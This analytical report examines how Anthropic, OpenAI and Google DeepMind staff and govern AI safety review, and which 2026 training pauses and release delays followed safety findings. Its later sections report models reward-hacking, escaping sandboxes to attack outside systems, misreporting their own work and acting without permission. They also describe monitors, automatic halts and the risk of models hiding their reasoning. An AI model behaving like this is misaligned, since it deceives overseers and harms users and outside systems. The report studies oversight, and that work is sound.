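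The remaining three are less clearly assurance jobs. Anthropic wanted a program manager to "own the operations behind" its Responsible Scaling Policy, including the flow of risk reports and board approvals. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* will "streamline our safety review process". Both would coordinate a safety argument, but it is unclear whether they would write or judge it. OpenAI's *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems*, a job it lists under marketing, will be the "editorial driver behind system cards". The editor must decide which caveats to highlight and where a claim needs more evidence, which are assurance tasks, but will also shape how the public sees the company.

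Some of the advertised staff will run evaluations. OpenAI's biological and chemical researcher will be responsible for the "scientific validity" of its dangerous-capability tests. The two Google DeepMind engineers will work on "measuring and assessing risk from frontier models". Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst* for safety evaluations also belongs in this group despite the title, because the analyst will spend the run-up to launches "running evaluations, monitoring and interpreting results".

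Six of the adverts are for staff who build safeguards. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards* will "help build safety and oversight mechanisms". Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* will work on "researching and implementing defenses" against misuse, and its *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* will work on "building defense-in-depth" against misaligned models used inside Google. At OpenAI, the *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* joins a team responsible for "misuse and misalignment safeguards", and the *Technical Program Manager, AI Safety & Safeguards* joins one that works to "turn safety commitments into deployed systems". OpenAI also wanted someone to "build policy artifacts that support model training".

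Six of the advertised roles **enforce usage policy**, five of them at Anthropic. The chemical and explosives analyst and the *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Bio Harms* both have a duty to "read real model interactions". The *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* is responsible for "detecting and mitigating" those risks. The chemical weapons policy manager, who will "shape how AI systems handle" information about such weapons, is included because the job involves deciding which uses are allowed and which are forbidden. Anthropic's *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator* is responsible for "detecting, investigating, and disrupting" misuse for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The sixth role, OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)*, is on a team "identifying and investigating misuses of our products".

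**Legal, regulatory or audit.** Anthropic's *AI Compliance Officer*, in Dublin, will "own the compliance controls framework" for rules such as the EU AI Act, test the controls, and prepare the company for audits and inspections. Anthropic expects the officer to build a small team, so this advert could also lead to several hires. Its *Regulatory Counsel, AI Regulation* will "own US regulatory compliance deliverables", including safety frameworks and incident reports. Anthropic wanted another lawyer mainly for online content rules, but also for "transparency reporting" and dealings with the European AI Office. It described its *Safety & Security Counsel* as a "first-line legal advisor".

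The other two posts are in OpenAI's security department. The *Program Manager, Product Lifecycle Assurance* will "help scale" its governance, risk and compliance work, and the *GRC Program Manager, Product and Customer Trust* will do the same for "regulatory readiness" and customer trust. OpenAI uses "assurance" for both jobs to mean security compliance. A search for that word would find these two posts but probably miss most of the seven people who would work on safety arguments.

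| Class | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes or checks safety arguments | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Runs evaluations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Builds safeguards | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Enforces usage policy | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Legal, regulatory or audit | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 10 | 4 | 28 |

No class dominates the sample, partly because it includes most of the easily found posts on safety arguments. The Inference Jobs listing is a better guide to the balance within Anthropic's Safeguards vacancies. By the same test, nine of the 14 named posts are in usage policy enforcement, three in building or managing safeguards, and two in evaluations. But a listing of trust and safety jobs would leave out lawyers and risk report staff, so it cannot show how common enforcement posts are compared with theirs. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, there is too little evidence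 to say more than that building safeguards is at least as common in the sample as any other class.

Pay also differs between the classes. Anthropic offered $260,000 to $310,000 for the risk report specialist and $320,000 to $485,000 for a Safeguards software engineer. OpenAI offered up to $328,000 for the governance program manager and up to $455,000 for the biological and chemical researcher. These figures exclude equity, and engineers are well paid everywhere. Still, they suggest that the companies mostly want editors and project managers to handle the safety argument, and expect researchers they already employ to provide the technical judgement.

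### Adverts that fit two classes

The weapons posts are the hardest to classify, because experts who know which questions are dangerous are useful at several stages. Anthropic's threat investigator will investigate users, develop ways of detecting them and build defences. According to OpenAI's fuller description, its abuse investigator will also "identify gaps in existing safeguards, evaluations, or monitoring systems", which is a checker's task. An earlier Anthropic advert, *Safeguards Senior Analyst, Bio Harms*, combined enforcement with on-call duty across the Policy and Enforcement teams, so the same analyst might both study long-term trends and handle urgent cases.

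In 2025, Anthropic advertised for a *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)* on a team that builds safety systems and also sets "policy boundaries". OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* belongs to a team that writes rules for model behaviour and defines the criteria for testing it.

Someone else could reasonably classify several of these adverts differently. Leaving out the two program managers and the system card editor would reduce the class for safety arguments from seven adverts to four. Adding OpenAI's model policy post, whose holder will "contribute to system cards, safety reports" and launch reviews, would increase it from seven to eight.

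### Changes from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic used the phrase "safety case" more prominently in its 2024 adverts than in the 2026 ones. It advertised for a *Safety Cases Manager, Responsible Scaling Team*. According to its *Generalist, Responsible Scaling Team* advert, it also wanted two leads titled Safety Case Specialist, one for capability evaluations and one for safeguards. It advertised the safeguards role separately as *Safety Case Specialist (Safety Mitigations)*.

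The same team also sought an *Evaluations Manager*, a *Head of Responsible Scaling* and a risk manager. According to *Risk Manager, Responsible Scaling Team*, the risk manager would run "fire drills" to find weaknesses in the company's safety policy, keep confidential channels for raising concerns, and help brief the board. As advertised, this was a small second-line department. No 2026 advert in the sample describes a job quite like the risk manager's.

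By 2026, job adverts mentioned safety cases less prominently. Anthropic listed experience with them as desirable for its risk report specialist. According to Kalinga TV's *$555,000 salary with equity*, OpenAI's advert for a Head of Preparedness included "formal safety cases" among the uses of test results. "Risk report" became the more common term at Anthropic. The company's January 2026 advert, *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, was for a "pragmatic generalist" to add capacity. The later advert for a similar job described a continuous cycle of evaluations, risk reports and board approvals. The change fits the revised policy of February 2026, which made risk reports regular.

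Adverts have also become more specific about regulatory duties. An earlier Anthropic advert for counsel referred to "emerging laws" and AI safety regulation in general, whereas the Dublin post names the EU AI Act and SB 53. This doesn't prove that regulatory posts became more common, since no company could have asked for experience with SB 53 before the bill existed.

There are too few archived adverts to show a numerical trend. The six from 2024 all come from one team at Anthropic, with none from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and job sites keep old copies haphazardly. Anthropic also grew so fast over these years that adverts for almost any kind of post would have increased. A fair test would compare each class's share of a company's vacancies on similar dates each year. Denain and Hutcheson made that comparison for sales posts, but there seems to be no published equivalent for safety arguments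 or regulatory reporting.

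## What formal power do these teams hold?

Job adverts describe a reviewer's work but rarely whether anyone must follow the reviewer's advice. The companies' published policies are better evidence, although they describe intended rather than actual practice. At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make the final decision, and the staff who write or check safety arguments advise them. Google DeepMind leaves the judgement to a governance body that it does not name. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a stronger check on training runs, giving each of several senior leaders a veto.

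A chief executive can overrule an adviser, but can overrule a reviewer with a veto only by breaking or changing the rule that grants it. How much any of these powers matters therefore depends on whether the reviewer reports to the person who wants the launch, and on whether the company can change the rule without outside approval.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The Safety Advisory Group is a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, it approves the company's accounts of how severe harm could happen, settles doubts about whether the framework covers a particular model, and may ask independent experts for an opinion. After reading the reports on a model, it judges how dangerous the model is and recommends what to do. The "leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether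 to release the model and whether to accept any remaining risk.

Under the framework, the group has no power to "filibuster" a release. If it withholds its recommendation, the leadership may decide without it. The group must also try to recommend measures that are as targeted and undisruptive as possible, so it has to consider the effect on the business as well as the danger.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership may renew. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and the company expects that role to rotate. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that in April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had consolidated all its safety governance under the group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. The spokesperson said that one-year terms balanced continuity with fresh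 perspectives. They also allow the leadership to remove a persistent objector by not renewing their term.

A chief executive who overruled a clear warning from the group would still have to expect colleagues to find out. OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, its decisions and its reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information.

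### What OpenAI's board can do

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, let the board block a release that the company's leaders had judged safe, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Introduces New Governance Model for AI Safety Oversight*. Under the 2025 version, the board's Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes", may review decisions, and may require reports and information from the leadership. The board may still reverse a decision or order a different course where necessary.

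The framework does not require leadership to wait for the committee before releasing a model. The board can order the company to withdraw an online model, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it. Because the board no longer gets a monthly report, the committee also has to know when to ask for information.

OpenAI's framework also gives members of the Safety Advisory Group no right to take a disagreement to the board. Any employee may report a suspected breach of the framework under the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate such reports. The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 addressed an open letter to the board's members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after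 'significant breach of trust'*. They published the letter after their dismissal, so it does not show whether a serving employee could have got the same concerns onto the Safety and Security Committee's agenda.

### A veto over training runs

The Preparedness Framework mostly governs releases. OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 deal with an earlier stage, frontier reinforcement learning runs, and do not cover a model's use inside the company or its public release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a full account of the procedure:

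1. Before a run starts or continues, staff complete a safety case. It covers how they train the model to behave well, how they contain it and how they monitor it.
2. A colleague writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the safety case. They include the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
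4. During the run, monitoring systems send priority alerts to staff. If nobody acknowledges an alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, staff carry out a prepared plan to pause all the affected runs.

The technical guidelines describe evidence a reviewer could ask for. Under them, staff should fix training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, blocking the run if a set threshold is crossed. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. Teams should attack their own sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models run, using versions of the model from the current training run. They should also store records of the model's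 actions in a form nobody can alter.

The dissent report is the closest OpenAI has come to the job of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, but it is a task for one run rather than the work of a standing team. It is unclear whether the dissenter must come from outside the training team. Mowshowitz lists this part of the guidelines under the heading "Dissents (pre-mortems)". In a pre-mortem, usually a project's own members imagine that it has failed and explain why. An insider would know where the safety case was weak but would be criticising close colleagues' work, often in front of a shared manager.

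If research executives' performance reviews counted the safety case and the response to any incident, the people with the most control over a run would have a personal reason to take both seriously. But if executives lost credit for every reported incident, they would have a reason to define incidents narrowly or not look for them, as well as a reason to prevent them. Other parts of the guidelines would make concealment harder. Employees could request the original records of a misaligned model's behaviour, and OpenAI would publish its findings after an investigation and notify affected outsiders as soon as possible. The Safety and Security Committee could see the safety case, and auditors would get enough access to check it.

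Mowshowitz thinks full implementation would leave OpenAI "miles ahead" of its current position, but he objects that all the named veto-holders are managers. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a run is not held at only one level of the company. More people could then halt an expensive run over a mistaken worry, but that would usually only cause a delay, and a mistaken approval could do much more harm.

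### Which parts are in force?

OpenAI wrote the September guidelines largely as recommendations and called safety cases an "aspirational north star". IT之家 reported that OpenAI said it had begun to put the guidelines into practice. The table below combines those statements with OpenAI's 18 November post.

| Part of the arrangement | Public status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety cases for training | OpenAI says it has introduced them |
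| Safety review before employees use a model, and again before public release | Required |
| Review of those decisions by the Safety Advisory Group | Possible; decisions "may be reviewed" with the group |
| Oversight by the board's committee | Possible, in the same sentence |
| Veto for each senior reviewer | Proposed in September, with implementation under way |
| Dissent report and the training team's reply | Proposed in September, with implementation under way |
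| Accountability in performance reviews | Proposed in September, with implementation under way |
| Automatic pause when nobody acknowledges an alert | Proposed in September, with implementation under way; staff already had a duty to pause by hand |

The phrase "may be reviewed" has two plausible readings. OpenAI may have been summarising for the public, in which case the stricter rule of the 2025 framework still applies and the group examines every covered release. Or the new stage reviews may have become the main decision, with the group seeing only the cases referred to it. In that case the group has lost power, because whoever runs the stage review would choose what it sees. In setting out the requirement, OpenAI does not say who conducts the review or who can refuse to let a model advance.

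The duty to pause manually predates the guidelines and is more definite. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described the rules in August. Automated monitors flag possible attempts by a model to break out of its limits, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. Since August it has also covered every use of the stronger Astra model with tools.

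This rule favours stopping when nobody is sure, unlike the release process, where leadership can go ahead without the Safety Advisory Group's advice. It also lets the staff who handle the alert decide, rather than executives. But it applies only to what the monitors have detected. A reviewer who thinks a safety case is badly argued has no equivalent power to stop the work while others check.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

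Anthropic's risk reports need approval from both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so on paper the officer can refuse a report that the chief executive wants. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no equivalent power. It is less clear what a refusal would stop, because each regular report covers all of Anthropic's public models and withholding approval from one might not delay any particular launch.

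Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*. Both now receive every risk report, but only after the two executives have approved it, so they do not make the judgement themselves. The trust's influence is even less direct, because it helps choose the directors but does not make decisions about models.

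Critics at Anthropic have one advantage over those at OpenAI: their written objections go to the board with the report, so directors learn of disagreements without having to ask. OpenAI documents the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, but under its framework the board's committee has to request it.

Anthropic's employees can take concerns to an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's reporting line. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that in autumn 2026 the company also gave METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems and offices, and told employees to share information with them, except for categories such as model designs. That gives worried employees an approved outsider to talk to. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI fired him for breach of trust because he talked to a third party through unsanctioned channels. Staff are safer when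 the company has told them in advance which conversations it allows.

### Google DeepMind's councils

In February 2025, Google DeepMind named three councils that might approve response plans, but it did not name them as approvers of safety cases. The list began with "such as", so another body could approve the plans instead. The councils may well judge safety cases too, since the work is similar, but the Launch Review forum is at least as likely to do so.

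Whichever Google body reviews safety cases has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group, which only makes recommendations. Google cannot release a model that has reached a critical level until that body finds the safety case adequate. But this requirement is a weak check if the body consists of the executives who set the launch date. Google has not published a way for reviewers who are overruled to appeal to the board of Alphabet, its parent company. At all three companies, though, safety staff should have the anonymous channel to directors that California's SB 53 requires.

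### Whom do the reviewers answer to?

At OpenAI, the people with formal power over a safety argument mostly answer to the people who want the model released. The chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group, directly or through a designate, and then decides on the release. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, reports to an executive who is also responsible for research. Mark Chen justified this new reporting line in a memo to staff by saying that faster training and much shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate than ever, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

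The veto in the September guidelines partly makes up for this, because Jain could stop a run without her manager's permission. But her manager still influences her pay and promotion, and may have a stake in the run. The other named veto-holders are the research lead or vice president and the chief scientist, whose main job is to produce better models. The research lead may also be the executive accountable for the safety case, in which case their approval would add little independence.

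The best argument for this arrangement is that researchers understand the risks of a run better than a distant committee could, and can stop the run before months of work have made people reluctant to abandon it. The Three Lines Model allows that kind of control in the first line but also calls for a separate check. In these documents, OpenAI's only check that is clearly outside management is the board's committee, which reviews the work of others and relies on them for information.

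Anthropic's arrangement has a similar weakness. The two signatures are those of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, who took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, was also the company's chief science officer and a co-founder. A co-founder is harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee, so his signature may be a real check, but he also has more to gain from a successful launch than almost anyone else. The Alignment Stress-Testing team is more independent of the writers than either signatory is of the business, but it has no vote.

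Google DeepMind's councils vary in independence. The Trust & Compliance Council belongs to Google rather than Google DeepMind, so it is further from the people who build Gemini. Shane Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, and in 2024 he was also the executive sponsor of the safety team that assesses frontier risks. If the council judged that team's safety cases, he would be judging work he had sponsored. This conflict differs from wanting a quick launch, and it might make a reviewer too trusting without making him reckless.

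### Who can change the rules?

OpenAI can change the Preparedness Framework without anyone else's consent. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations, and the leadership decides, though the board can reverse its decisions. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI uses to meet its legal duties, several senior people may propose changes, including the general counsel, the chief compliance officer and the Head of Preparedness, a post that may now be vacant. The legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are necessary. OpenAI presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and publishes them with reasons within 30 days.

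OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development of any model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Astra, released in September 2026, was the first serious test of this rule. OpenAI had said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it was still rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and described the stronger safeguards it required.

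OpenAI set the threshold, judged that its model had crossed it, and defined the safeguards that would let work continue. It deserves some credit for making a commercially awkward designation that no outsider forced on it. But nobody outside the company had to agree that the new safeguards met a Critical standard. The Preparedness Framework's rule on halting development may also not be legally enforceable. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California's law, and it has no equivalent instruction to halt development at a set level. The state's attorney general could probably act more easily on a promise in that framework than on one in the Preparedness Framework.

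A company can withdraw its pledge to pause development, as Anthropic did. In an early comparison of three developers' policies, METR found that all three set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped its pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

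Anthropic's rule change weakens the reviewers. A finding that safeguards were inadequate used to be a reason to stop in itself, but now the company must also believe that it is well ahead of its rivals. Executives make that judgment, and reviewers of a safety argument would find it hard to contest because they have no special knowledge of rivals' progress. There is still a serious argument for the change. If Anthropic stopped, a less careful company might develop the same dangerous technology anyway. An honest policy may also be better than a pledge that a company would abandon under pressure.

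OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first conclude that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind lets safety case writers cite rivals' less protected models when arguing that a release adds little danger. OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding of the three because outsiders can at least check whether it announced the change.

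The law does little to limit changes to a company's framework. California requires companies to publish a justification for changes, and Illinois requires an audit of whatever framework the company has, but neither state requires approval for a change.

The September guidelines have their own column in the table because OpenAI has not confirmed that every part of them is in force.

| Right | OpenAI, releases | OpenAI, training runs (September 2026 guidelines) | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
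|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend or criticise | Safety Advisory Group | Writer of the dissent report | Internal reviewers, whose criticism goes to the board | Frontier Safety staff probably draft the argument; no internal critic named |
| Approve | Chief executive or designate | Research lead or vice president, head of safety and chief scientist | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, for risk reports | "Appropriate governance function" |
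| Veto | Board, by reversing a decision | Each senior reviewer | Either approver can withhold approval of a report | The same function, by finding a safety case inadequate |
| Board's role | Committee may review and demand information | Committee has access to the safety case | Board and trust receive approved reports | No appeal route published |
| Staff channel | Raising Concerns Policy | Access to incident records on request | An executive who does not report to the officer | Channel required by California law |
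| Change the rules | Leadership, after the group's advice; board may reverse | OpenAI, which is still developing them | Anthropic, as in February 2026 | Google |
| Does the reviewer report to someone who wants the launch? | Yes, for the advisory group; no, for the board | Largely yes | Largely yes, for the officer; no, for the board | Unclear; Google's central council is further from the builders |
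| Can the company rewrite the rule alone? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it publishes its reasons | Yes, if it publishes its reasons |

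## Have these teams stopped or changed anything?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training, delayed models or withheld them from the public on safety grounds, often after their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on outside computer systems during tests or training. Safety staff or automated monitors raised several of the concerns before any outsider did. But neither company appears to have described a case in which criticism of a written safety argument stopped a release or a training run.

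### OpenAI's August pauses

OpenAI slowed its work in several steps, for different reasons. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July, it responded to the breach by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running on any job that could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then decided job by job what could resume.

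In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, based on a few days of evaluations and on expert assessments. It then paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Fortune (2026) notes that the Preparedness Framework had already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold, so the evaluation results triggered an existing rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans, which makes a government order unlikely.

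OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It gave both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra results as reasons, but told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In September, it wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its systems. The incident and the Astra results probably both contributed, but OpenAI has published nothing that shows how much each one mattered.

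The largest run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI did not say how much the delay cost, but wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) treats this as a fifth of a whole computing cluster, which overstates the increase because the estimate covers only the activity that OpenAI monitors.

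Fortune described the August pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety, but the company had already taken a smaller step. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, OpenAI said it had suspended employees' access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. It used those failures to build new evaluations.

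### The September halt and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again after an incident on 20 September. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian news report, dates the restart to 1 October and says that an automated monitor, itself an AI model, detected the problem. OpenAI had widened its monitoring after July in response to an outside event that summer, and the wider monitoring caught the September problem. The monitor flagged one run, but someone senior must have decided to halt the others, and OpenAI has not said who.

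OpenAI later said that the halt had hurt it competitively, according to Infocom, a Greek trade publication summarising a TechCrunch report. It also complained that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. Since then it has built a system called Control Room, which can stop any research job within 35 seconds of an order. If Control Room fails, every request to a model is blocked until it recovers. This setting was already in force for frontier research in November. Control Room should make a future halt quicker to carry out, but not make the decision to halt any easier.

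OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported on 28 September, is the best public example of in-house safety testing changing a release. In an interview quoted by Mowshowitz, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said this model was a separate case from those it had stopped training the week before.

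Researchers raised the concern during internal testing, but it is unclear who made the decision. Sam Altman called it part of the "normal course" of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. His description is plausible, since customers do not want an assistant that misreports its own work. But the episode is a weak test of the safety staff's influence, because their advice matched the company's commercial interest. OpenAI also gave up little, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to train later models from the same base.

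For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that can block use inside the company. This gives the testers' findings some force before employees start to depend on a model, when stopping would cause little disruption.

### What Anthropic stopped before the summer

Anthropic's earliest documented interventions in 2026 came from its own monitoring, months before anyone knew of the incidents. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how staff noticed in February that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what the task was meant to teach. Anthropic went back to a version saved before the behavior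 appeared, losing three days of training, and changed the tasks so that the model would not learn it again.

By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, faster than its staff could check them. Some training runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning, which the company tries hard to avoid. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. The teams responsible for environment quality and monitoring rebuilt the checking system, and during the freeze they flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Every repaired environment needed a new certificate before reuse.

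This is real influence for people whose job is to check, but it was incomplete. Human reviewers had dismissed some of the monitors' flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

Few companies publish any test of what would have happened without a safety function, but Anthropic tried to estimate what the checks had achieved. It trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack simulated outside systems, and it did so more than the company's public models. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the checks, because an unfiltered training mix would have contained far fewer bad environments.

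In early April Anthropic's security team also began a companywide hardening effort that took priority over other work, including research. The transfer of roughly 150 product engineers that the company disclosed in August was part of this effort, so it came before the incidents were known. Product teams paused most new features. By early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work.

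### The summer pauses and the six-week delay

The summer pauses followed a search of Anthropic's evaluation records, which the company began only after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and stopped higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By 31 August the evaluations and most of the training had resumed under tighter conditions. In a later assessment, Anthropic said that "our pre-release auditing did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

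Anthropic's public statements lagged behind its actions. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported the company's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training environments for several weeks and that most were running again. Unless "several weeks" meant a very short time, the pause was under way when the Axios article was published.

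Employees who were not reviewers may also have had some effect. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 staff at four developers signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. Given the order of events, the incidents are a simpler explanation for Anthropic's pause, but the letter gave executives, several of whom signed it, a reason to talk about restraint in public.

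On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that pretraining of the company's next frontier model would be delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first long stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's statement that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. He said the company had raised the security and alignment standards it wanted to meet first. More than 100 employees were moving to safety projects, in addition to dozens who had already moved. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

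*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month, listing it among the risks to the business in its filing of 26 October. The decision was therefore made by that date. The article objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. It accepts that something in the schedule probably moved, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. That risk makes the filing better evidence than the essay, but the filing doesn't show whether a safety reviewer, a security engineer or the chief executive first asked for more time.

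### Breaches, tests and written arguments

The table sorts these decisions by what came immediately before them.

| Decision | What raised the concern | Disclosed cost | What it followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic rolls back Mythos Preview training, February 2026 | Signs of cheating that staff noticed | Three days of training | Internal monitoring |
| Anthropic freezes changes to training environments, April 2026 | Flawed environments and accidental training on reasoning | About a month without changes | Internal monitoring |
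| OpenAI suspends access to a long-running model, by July 2026 | Failures during internal use | None given | Limited internal use |
| Anthropic pauses cyber evaluations and some training, summer 2026 | A search of its records after OpenAI's disclosure, and a British government report | Several weeks for some training | Breaches |
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra, 7 August 2026 | Evaluations and expert assessments | Delays, with no figure | Tests against a written threshold |
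| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, August 2026 | The July incident and the Astra results | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | A breach and tests together |
| OpenAI halts its most capable models, 20 September 2026 | An automated monitor | 11 days and a competitive cost | A breach |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers running internal tests | One release | Alignment tests |
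| Anthropic delays pretraining, by October 2026 | No specific source named | At least six weeks | New internal standards, by its own account |

The restrictions on Astra came closest to following a written safety argument, because a test result met a threshold and triggered a rule in a published policy, but nobody had to find a flaw in a document to impose them. On 18 November, OpenAI wrote that its new requirements, including safety cases, "slow the pace of model releases", but it named no release or run that a safety case had held up. The Insider reports that any research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification, so reviewers presumably reject some. A published count of refusals would be the most direct evidence that safety cases do more than accompany decisions already made.

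Anthropic's pilot sabotage report had smaller but better documented effects, such as the change to training that followed its review. No launch depended on the report, so it shows that a safety argument can improve a company's practices, but not that one can stop a launch.

### Reviews that came late or lost

Most of the evidence that these teams lack influence is older. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had cut its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risk to about a week to meet a May launch date. The company replied that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came late, prompting the complaint from British lawmakers, and xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests. Late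 publication doesn't prove late testing, but outsiders could not check the safety claims while people were already using the models.

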